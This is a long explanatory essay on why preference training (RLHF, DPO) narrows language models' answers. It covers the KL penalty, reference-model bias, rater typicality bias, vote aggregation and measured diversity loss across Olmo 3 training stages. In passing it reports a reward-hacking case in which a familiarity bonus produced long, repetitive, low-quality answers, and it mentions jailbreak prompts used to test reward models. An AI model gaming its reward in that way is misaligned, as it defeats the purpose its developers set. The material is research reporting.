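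The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that the first project to apply RLHF to language models kept adjusting β to hold the divergence near a chosen level. Later projects mostly fixed β at a small value. One current open-source training library uses 0.05, which would turn 55/45 into 98/2. Several recent recipes for reasoning models and agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty for diverging from a reference model.

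There is some direct evidence that a weaker penalty has the predicted effect. Dierking and colleagues used RLHF and DPO to train models to favour one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism versus collectivism. The favoured side became more dominant in the models' default answers as the penalty weakened and as training went on. In some RLHF runs, the researchers simulated disagreement by flipping the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions, and they report that the default shifted to the favoured side across their training setups.

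### What the reference model brings with it

The reference model has been mostly neutral so far, but real ones seldom are. One might give the majority's answer only 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. With raters split 55/45 and β = 0.1, training still multiplies those odds by 7.4. The majority's answer then appears about 45% of the time, so the answer most raters rejected remains slightly more common.

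In this case preference optimisation widened the output distribution, raising the effective number of answers from 1.22 to 1.98. Skobelev and colleagues are therefore right to say that whether the optimum is narrower than human answers depends on the reward, the reference model and the human population used for comparison. They also separate two sources of excess repetition. One is the distance between the trained model and the optimum, which more data may remove. The other is the distance between the optimum and the human answers, which can remain however much data there is.

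The two answers balance in this example only because of the particular settings, though. They are equally likely at a β of about 0.09, and as β falls below that, the majority's answer quickly becomes dominant.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same ratio of two probabilities in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that under common settings the concentrated distribution is the correct solution, rather than a side effect of poor data or unstable training, as researchers often assume. In their account, even perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would arrive at it. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of just 0.1 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally likely before training.

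Their other main result concerns answers with equal rewards. This is the normal situation when a program checks the answers, because every correct answer then earns 1 and every wrong one 0. With no reward gap, the exponential equals 1 and drops out:

P(A) / P(B) = ref(A) / ref(B)

If the reference model gives one correct solution 99 times as often as another, the optimal model does too, whatever the value of β. Training moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones but keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one.

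To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. This is more extreme than their formula predicts, because the optimum would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Any run that settled on 2, the initially less likely number, had therefore not reached the optimum. The experiment is good evidence that equal rewards fail to protect variety, but part of the collapse must have come from the training process rather than the objective.

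In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) object to the reference model's influence even at β = 1, where the objective adds no amplification. An answer that 55% of raters prefer reaches only 12% if its starting share is 10%. The trained model matches the raters' split only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If the reference model gives one answer nearly all the probability, the trained model will too, whatever the raters said. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, meaning that the minority's preferences have almost no effect on the trained model. The same can happen to a majority's preferences.

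To check how often reference models strongly favor one answer over another, Xiao and colleagues generated two answers per prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain some of the imbalance, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes a long answer far less probable than a short one. The measurements also describe particular texts rather than views. A model can give each wording of a minority view a tiny probability and still express that view often, because the view has so many possible wordings.

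### Would a different penalty help?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty makes the loss worse. Xiao and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the best model gives the majority's answer every time, even if the raters split 51/49. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it.

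This seems the better description, but Slocum and colleagues do have a point about what the penalty contains. It splits into two parts:

−KL(model ‖ reference) = entropy of the model's answers + average log-probability of those answers under the reference model

The entropy term of the KL penalty rewards variety, and the cross-entropy term rewards answers to which the reference model already gives high probability. Because β multiplies both terms, developers can't reward variety more without also pulling the model harder towards those answers. Soft Preference Learning, which Slocum and colleagues propose as a remedy, weights the two terms separately.

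A popular alternative is to reverse the KL divergence. The usual penalty averages over the model's own answers, so an answer that the model never gives adds nothing to it. Forward KL, written KL(reference ‖ model), averages over the reference model's answers instead and becomes infinite if the model gives any of them zero probability. SFT minimises a divergence of this kind, and many researchers expect forward KL to preserve all the reference model's answers.

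GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition doesn't carry over. When a model is flexible enough, minimising the divergence in either direction brings it to the target, so the target's shape matters more than the direction. Adding forward KL to a reward also doesn't turn training into SFT on some target. It produces a different optimum:

optimal probability of y = β × (reference probability of y) / (Λ − r(y))

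Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the 55/45 split with an even reference model, this formula gives the majority's answer 81% at β = 0.1, compared with 88% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01 it gives 97.6%, so an answer that nearly half the raters preferred appears about once in 41 attempts, rather than about twice in a billion under the usual penalty. Forward KL also leaves the reference model's ratios unchanged when rewards are equal.

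Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for f-divergences, a family of alternatives that includes both directions of KL. For each one, the optimal probability is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, so the reference model's imbalance always carries over. For nearly all of them, the model would not match the raters' split exactly even with β = 1 and an even reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead, and Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with one that doesn't use a reference model.

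### How closely real training follows the formula

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter to a user. In the 80/20 example, the minority's answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, so someone would have to ask roughly 727,000 times for an even chance of seeing it at least once.

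A better defence is that developers stop training long before the optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, but say it can't remove it, because training still moves the model towards a biased target. Lambert cites research showing that reinforcement learning tends towards high-reward solutions close to the starting model, even with no explicit penalty. In a chat experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a reward model using two standard algorithms. The number of functionally distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and to 3.88 with the other, changes well within the margin of error. Embedding-based variety did fall, from 0.22 to 0.19. These changes are far short of the near-certainty that the formula can produce, so the worked examples show where the objective leads and aren't forecasts for a particular model.

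Training can also narrow a model's answers more than the optimum does. Dymetman considers the case where rewards are 0 or 1 and β is very small. The optimum then drops nearly all the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions, but a real model may be unable to represent that distribution. Memorizing one correct answer is much easier for a model than spreading its probability correctly over thousands of them.

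Dymetman's example uses three-token sequences over a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is correct if its last token equals its first, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model generates the last token without access to the first, so it can't represent the ideal distribution. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences whose tokens are all the same. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one sequence. Other settings of the same limited model came much closer to the ideal distribution, but they scored worse on the objective because they produced more wrong answers.

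This toy model was built to have a blind spot, and nobody knows how severe the equivalent limits are in a large language model. But Dymetman also found collapse at very small β in a version with no blind spot, where the path that training took caused the collapse. The runs that ended with only 1s or only 2s suggest that something similar can happen in a full-sized language model.

DPO has a further difficulty with pairs of answers that only one rater judged. For such a pair, the share p in the formula is 1, so the odds are infinite and no β above zero makes the optimum moderate. The model stays short of certainty because similar pairs have conflicting judgements or because training stops.

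A model can learn to rank responses accurately and still fail to write coherent ones. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to driving situations, using a method related to DPO but with no reference model. The model put the best response first in 99.5% of new examples, but when it generated text, almost every sample degenerated into repeating one meaningless token. The training loss depends only on differences between responses, so the probabilities of good and bad responses can fall together without changing the loss, while other text becomes more probable. The same collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models, but ordinary DPO did not produce it even with three times as much training. No rater preferred the repeated token, so mode collapse in a preference-trained model isn't always an amplified preference.

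### When the disagreement is noise

Developers sometimes want to amplify the majority, because raters misread questions, get tired and click the wrong button. If 80% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives it 99.9999% of the time is more accurate than they are. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the data set they used, and that much of this is probably random error. When disagreement is random error, concentrating on the majority works like taking a vote. In their tests on mathematics problems, standard DPO did best on the easy and medium ones, where trying varied approaches has little value.

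The objective treats all disagreement alike. An 80/20 split produces the same reward gap of 1.39, and therefore the same near-certainty, whether people disagree about a fact or about values.

Modelling raters individually helps with some kinds of noise. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each rater is and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. On data from 227 people, this raised the win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO from 36.7% to 41.1% on a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length. The method estimated that most raters were reliable and gave less weight to a sizeable group. But a rater who often disagrees with the others may be careless or may want something different, and a higher average win rate doesn't show which.

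Amplification can also create a preference out of noise. Suppose people are indifferent between two synonyms and 100 raters each pick one. More than a third of the time, one word will lead by 55 to 45 or more by chance. If the reward model learns that gap, the optimal model at β = 0.1 uses the leading word at least 88% of the time, and at β = 0.01 it practically never uses the other one.

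## What raters' choices reward and leave out

Preference training amplifies small leads, so it matters why one answer leads another. Often the leading answer is better, but it may also lead because raters like text that sounds familiar, or because developers pooled the choices of people who want different things.

### A taste for the familiar

People tend to like things more after seeing them often (the mere-exposure effect) and to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) builds on such findings and proposes that raters prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers. The paper calls this typicality bias and argues that it can cause mode collapse even when the reward model and the training are perfect.

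Their model splits an answer's reward into two parts:

reward of y = true usefulness of y + α × ln(base probability of y)

The base model's probability serves as a measure of familiarity, because base training gives common text a high probability. α is the strength of the bias, and at α = 0 only usefulness counts. The optimal model multiplies the reference probability by exp(reward/β), and the familiarity part of that factor is just the base probability to the power α/β. If the base model is also the reference model, the two probabilities combine:

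optimal probability of y ∝ (reference probability of y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness of y / β)

In practice, the reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so its probability and the base model's remain separate terms. The base model's probability is still raised to the power α/β.

Suppose a model gives three equally useful answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Unbiased raters would give all three the same reward, so the optimal model would keep those proportions. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These rescale to about 78%, 20% and 2%, the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The effective number of answers falls from 2.17 to 1.54. If α is four times β, the split becomes 97%, 3% and 0.01%.

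This can happen even when no raters are outvoted, because all of them can share the bias. Collecting more preference data doesn't remove it because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, a more accurate estimate of what raters prefer still contains the bias.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a public data set of real ratings. An Nvidia language model wrote four answers to each prompt, and about 200 people in the United States scored the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness score. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also had the higher helpfulness score more often than expected by chance. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07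 with GLM 4.5.

The appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* reports that when one answer was more familiar by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness score rose by 42–47%, which turns an even chance into about 59%. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for correctness gave slightly lower values of α (0.46 and 0.49).

The researchers estimated α as 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so the matching α is 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06, which barely changes the 60/30/10 split, whereas using 0.57 directly would wrongly give an exponent of 6.7. At β = 0.01, the correct exponent is 1.57, and the split becomes 72/24/4.

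The bias can still have a large effect on the choice between two texts, because the log-probabilities of long texts differ widely. If raters favour the more familiar of two texts by 59 to 41, training at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 38. Typicality bias may affect a model's phrasing more than its choice among opinions, since most opinions can be put in familiar words.

### Familiar text may also be clearer

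Two answers can be equally correct without being equally useful. The typicality test matched answers only on correctness, but the HelpSteer raters also scored coherence, which had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues, who made the data set, define coherence as consistency and clarity of expression. They even use a base model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, as an automatic test of coherence, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat the same quantity as familiarity. If raters chose probable answers because they were clearer, part of α should count as true usefulness. Matching the pairs on coherence as well would be an easy check, since the scores are in the data.

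An answer could also look familiar and helpful simply because it is long. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) finds that longer answers have higher average log-probabilities, because a model predicts later tokens more confidently than early ones. HelpSteer's raters gave somewhat higher helpfulness scores to wordier answers (a correlation of 0.26).

The size of the bias may also depend on how developers collect the ratings. In the successor data set, *HelpSteer2* (2024), the correlation of helpfulness with wordiness fell to 0.06, and its correlation with correctness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Correctness alone accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness, up from 73%, which leaves less room for a preference for familiar answers, or anything else, to affect the ratings. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that five base models gave the preferred answer a higher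 probability in 52–62% of pairs across four data sets, including HelpSteer2. But this test didn't match answers on correctness, and a model that can answer correctly will usually give the correct answer a higher probability.

Better evidence on clarity comes from fiction. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, paid 26 professional writers to read short passages closely and mark whether individual expressions made sense and seemed original. People wrote half of the passages, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the rest. In the models' passages, the rarer an expression's wording, the less likely the writers were to think it made sense in context. Rarity made no difference in the human passages. A rater who avoids unusual wording in a model's answer may therefore be avoiding mistakes. This could apply to HelpSteer, since all of its answers came from a model.

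Saakyan and colleagues also compared novelty with people's overall preferences, using GPT-5 to identify original expressions. Expert writers tended to prefer passages with more of them. Ordinary users of a website for comparing chatbots leaned the same way, though the result was borderline (p = 0.054). Typicality bias would lead us to expect the opposite, at least from the ordinary users. The comparison is loose, because an original expression can consist of quite probable words, and the experts were comparing human writing with a model's. Still, the strongest evidence for typicality bias comes from a data set with a lot of summarising, rewriting and extraction, while the theory matters most for jokes and stories, where many answers are equally good. I think raters probably have some such bias, but it is unclear how large it is in creative writing.

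However strongly people prefer familiar text, probability should not be mistaken for quality. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that after a bonus was added for answers with high probability under the reference model, average answer length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the answers became highly repetitive, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Raters' mild preference for the familiar is much weaker than that, but the result shows what a strong α would do.

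Some stock answers arise without biased raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an investigation into why one open model kept writing stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. The investigators traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data. Training on correctness alone can also favour familiar answers. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting, that a correct solution is more likely to gain probability if it was already probable under the base model.

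### When the raters are models

Language models now do much of the rating, and they too seem to rate predictable text higher. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges favored answers from their own model family. Accounting for the probability each judge assigned to the text removed 61% of that effect. The cause isn't certain, since better text could be both easier to predict and more highly rated.

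This could create a loop in which post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, that model then serves as a judge and rewards predictable writing, and the next model becomes narrower still. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested part of this loop on two open model families. They had the model from each training stage, from base model to DPO, choose the better of two stories by the other family. The models' own writing became more predictable with training, but their judging hardly changed. By the best estimates, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. Even on the pairs that differed most, growth of more than about five points was unlikely.

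The models were small and there were only ten story prompts, so the study could have missed a weak effect. Training did harm the judges in other ways, making them more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories, and unreliable when asked which story was "more creative". One judge chose a scrambled version over the original story 87% of the time.

### One score for people who disagree

Typicality bias can occur even when all raters have the same taste. When they want different things, a single score has to combine their preferences, and the usual training method determines how without anyone deciding on it.

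In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard reward learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

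When the Bradley–Terry model best fits the data, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins against every rival, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how many raters prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column:

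| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The best-fitting reward model scores B 0.31 higher than A, although a majority of raters put A first. It therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. If the reference model gives every response equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal model produces B about 95% of the time and A almost all the rest.

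Including C changes the winner from A to B, even though no rater ranks C above B, because B gains points each time a rater prefers it to C. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. With two answers, the Borda count is just the share of raters who prefer each one, so the result is majority rule, as in all the two-answer examples about amplification.

Whether B should win is debatable. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last, so the Borda count can be seen as a way to find a tolerable compromise. Here it even gives the minority its first choice. But it doesn't preserve variety, because the answer that 60% of raters liked best nearly disappears.

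The theorem assumes unlimited data and an equal chance of comparing any two answers. Real comparisons usually involve answers that the reference model wrote, so its common answers are compared with each other more often. If the model writes A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%, raters mostly compare A with B. The best fit to the same raters' choices then puts A ahead and predicts that 55% prefer it to B. The winner can therefore depend on how often the reference model writes each answer, even when nobody's opinion changes.

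Like many voting rules, the Borda count also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, then B's count drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. A paid rater who sees one pair at a time has little reason to try this, but an organised group of users giving feedback might.

### How much people care

Comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college, so training makes the assistant mention it less.

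Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and lose one unit of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning it then benefits customers by 1.2 units on average. But the raters' choices show only an 80/20 split against it, which at the usual settings is enough to make the optimal model almost stop mentioning it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The problem is worst when one answer divides people much more than the others do. When disagreement is spread evenly across the answers, the ranking normally matches the average benefit. They also warn that the opposite error, giving full weight to the strongest preferences, could lead a system to serve a small group of extremists.

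Hidden context can come from raters' instructions as well as from differences between groups of people. Raters for one widely used data set were told to choose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both kinds of comparison.

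### What a single reward can't do

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) divides raters into groups and shows that a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by the number of raters in each group. With an 80/20 mix of two groups, that average is four times as far from the minority's preferences as from the majority's. The paper's impossibility result is that the trained model must fall short of the best model for a given group by at least some minimum amount, which grows as the group's share of raters shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

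No model can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things, so some shortfall is unsurprising. The theorem shows how that shortfall depends on a group's size, but we can't use it to calculate the shortfall for a real model because it contains constants that nobody has measured.

The experiments are more informative, partly because in one of them the groups' preferences didn't conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues used simulated raters to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. Of the raters, 80% wanted positive reviews of any length and 20% wanted short reviews of any tone, so a short, positive review would have satisfied everyone. With a single reward, the model learned to write very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. A different training algorithm satisfied both groups, which shows that this failure was avoidable.

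In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played the part of two groups of users with different tastes, and the researchers varied how many users each group had. They then measured how often one reward model picked the answer that each group preferred:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

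Most of the harm to the minority had already occurred when it made up a third of users, a 2:1 ratio. When its share was smaller, the reward model predicted its preferences less accurately than chance. A group therefore doesn't have to be tiny to be harmed. However, the users were simulated, and real groups are rarely so uniform.

A score near the middle can hide strong disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study of raters in Malaysia, cites a survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported keeping privileges for Malays and indigenous peoples, while 48% preferred equal treatment. A reward model would score these positions almost equally, as if people were indifferent. But 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep the privileges, and 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment.

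### When several answers are acceptable

The usual comparison doesn't let raters approve of both answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (June 2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues examined how much agreement this conceals. They took 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work, based on Malaysian online discussions, and had three language models answer each one. Three of their 20 Malaysian participants then judged each answer separately as acceptable or not. The paper opens with the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer 1957 is right for Malaya, but Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak in 1963.

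For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority of the participants who judged them. A rule that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. Under that rule, the answers in position A appeared dominant, winning on 57 prompts, compared with 36 for B and 14 for C. But a majority accepted the A answer on 79 prompts, the B answer on 80 and the C answer on 73, which is close to a tie.

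The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily people accept answers when they can accept several. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Requiring all three participants to agree leaves 23 prompts, or 21%, against about 18% expected by chance. On 44 prompts no answer was the sole favourite, so the way the researchers broke ties may explain part of A's lead. Some of the answers were also similar, because the models tended to take safe, hedged positions.

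Chua and colleagues' criticism of forced choices is more convincing than their headline number, because they didn't train a reward model, and a real one scores every answer instead of discarding all but the winner. A rater who accepts two answers but has to pick one must choose for some lesser reason. If such raters choose more or less at random, the two answers get nearly equal scores and the optimal model keeps both. But suppose they choose the more familiar answer 59% of the time, as the HelpSteer figures suggest for a moderate difference in familiarity. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal model then gives the familiar answer 97% of the time, even though every rater would have accepted either one.

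## How much narrower models become, and at which training stage

Researchers compare copies of a model from different stages of its training because the formula for preference training doesn't show how much variety models lose in practice.

### Early evidence

The early discussion was based on a mistake about how one model was trained. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave far more predictable answers than the base model davinci. The title originally ended "due to RLHF", but the author then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, changed the title and added a correction at the top.

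OpenAI had in fact fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on samples that human raters had rated highly. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in this model than in OpenAI's RLHF models, which in some cases were even less predictable than base models. Raters still influenced text-davinci-002, because they had chosen its training samples.

For a more systematic comparison, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained the 7-billion-parameter base model LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on human-written summaries and then by RLHF with β = 0.05. They drew 16 summaries from each model for each of 500 posts, at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's, both in wording and in embedding distance. A third measure,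 which checks whether sentences from different summaries imply or contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference.

Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike after RLHF. This didn't happen when the researchers used the same reward model only to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, so the reward model alone can't explain the change.

On general instructions, initial tests showed no clear difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures are the reason. The measures suit answers of about a sentence, and RLHF models write longer answers, which distorts most such scores. The SFT model in this comparison may also have been narrow already, because it was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that was itself trained with RLHF.

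In theory, a larger β should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model, but when Kirk and colleagues increased β, the summaries became less varied. These runs therefore probably ended some distance from their optimum.

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured how diversity changed at each training stage in a series of models trained under controlled conditions. They measured variety in next-token predictions separately from variety in finished answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. The stage that most reduces variety in token predictions therefore may not be the one that makes finished answers most alike.

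### Three ways to train one base model

The most detailed stage-by-stage measurements come from Karouzos and colleagues, who tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, including the base model from which the others descend. The developers had trained it in three ways:

- **Think** reasons at length before answering. Its SFT examples came from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
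- **Instruct** answers directly. It started from the Think model as it stood after SFT, then had a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning too.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six variants with different rewards or lengths of training.

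Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks that ranged from summaries, code and mathematics to stories and contested questions. They removed the reasoning text and compared only the final answers. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety:

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
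|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of distinct answers in a set of 16, adjusted for similarity, was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for either finished assistant.

Instruct's 38% loss is measured against the base model, but its training started from a Think model that had already lost 62%. The second round of SFT therefore regained 24 percentage points on average. The same training method reduced variety with one data set and restored some of it with another, which is good evidence that the examples matter as much as the method. It doesn't show that the number of teachers made the difference, because the second data set also left out the reasoning and added other kinds of task. Retraining a narrow model on almost anything new might also restore a little variety. Karouzos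 and colleagues therefore say only that the loss varies with the data.

DPO reduced Instruct's variety by 23 points and Think's by 4, partly because Think had less variety before DPO. But the proportional drop was also larger for Instruct, at about 37% compared with 11% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO changes a model little when its answers are already alike, because the model then distinguishes little between the preferred and rejected answers. The two models also had different preference pairs, so this is only one possible explanation.

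The averages combine tasks with very different results. When predicting a program's output, Instruct lost 9 points at SFT and 63 at DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it lost 39 points at SFT, regained 21 at DPO and lost another 37 in reinforcement learning.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but improved much less than Think and Instruct. Its variants solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model chose RL-Zero's stories over the base model's about half the time, and Think's and Instruct's 97% of the time.

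The type of reward made some difference. RL-Zero kept 99% of the base model's variety when rewarded for following formatting instructions, and 88% when rewarded for working code. One variant, trained longer on code, raised its score on the HumanEval programming test from 2% to 67%, and its programs as a whole stayed as varied as the base model's. But its correct programs were more alike, with an embedding distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12.

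Karouzos and colleagues propose dropping the KL penalty as one way to keep more variety, because RL-Zero kept more and was trained without the penalty. But the reinforcement learning at the end of Instruct's training had no KL penalty either, and it still reduced variety. A simpler explanation is that RL-Zero's training moved it only a short way from the base model.

### New words for the same answer

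On most other tasks, as with the Olmo stories, content narrowed more than wording. Karouzos and colleagues tested contested topics using PRISM, a collection of prompts from people in many countries. Variety of wording rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in Think, while embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09, a loss of 78%. The rise in wording variety may be partly an artefact, because base models often repeat themselves within an answer at low temperatures, which lowers their score.

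PRISM was among the worst-affected tasks, though not quite the worst. Think lost 80% of its variety on one-sentence news summaries and 79% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Such a loss may only mean that the model has learned which fact matters in a news story, but on a moral or political question it could mean that some positions have disappeared.

Embedding distance can't show whether models express fewer viewpoints. If a model gave the same balanced overview 16 times, its answers would be very close together even though each covered every side. Karouzos and colleagues also checked for contradictions between answers, on a scale where anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed, but the researchers couldn't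 tell whether the model was taking different positions or was incoherent.

### Whether reasoning aloud causes the loss

A reasoning model might give similar answers because its long chain of reasoning leads to the same conclusion every time. If so, turning the reasoning off should restore the variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of Think's answers, so that the model had to answer without reasoning first.

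They report that variety did not recover on any task, but their figures show an exception for summarisation. Without reasoning, Think's embedding distance on the three summarisation tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.32, from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17. The summaries also got worse. On one of the news sets, a judge model preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. On the other twelve tasks, the average embedding distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning.

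Except in summaries, then, the narrowing is in what the model learned, and skipping the reasoning doesn't undo it. Skipping it did lower accuracy, from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval. Think had always reasoned before answering in training, so the test differed from its training, and a model trained from the start to answer directly might behave differently.

### Mistakes removed and good answers lost

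To find out whether models were losing good answers as well as mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks where a program can check the result, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If the models had lost only mistakes, the correct answers would be as varied as before.

The split depended heavily on the task. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions such as word limits, they report that 83% of the fall in diversity remained among correct answers. The share was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on a set of short programming problems called MBPP, and less than 10% on HumanEval.

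These percentages are less precise than they look. The paper's appendix lists the averages for each model, and subtracting them gives larger shares. On MBPP, the base model scored 0.291 for all answers and 0.196 for correct ones, while Instruct scored 0.069 and 0.058. The score fell by 0.222 for all answers and by 0.138 for correct ones, which is 62% of the overall fall. The same calculation gives 65% for Think on MBPP and 91–95% for the two models on IFEval. HumanEval still has the lowest share, about 10% for Instruct. By either calculation, some correct answers disappeared on most tasks.

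The comparison also mixes easy and hard problems. Variety among correct answers can be measured only on problems where a model got at least two of its 16 answers right, and the base model mostly did so on easier problems. If easier problems allow fewer solutions, the method underestimates how many good answers post-training removed.

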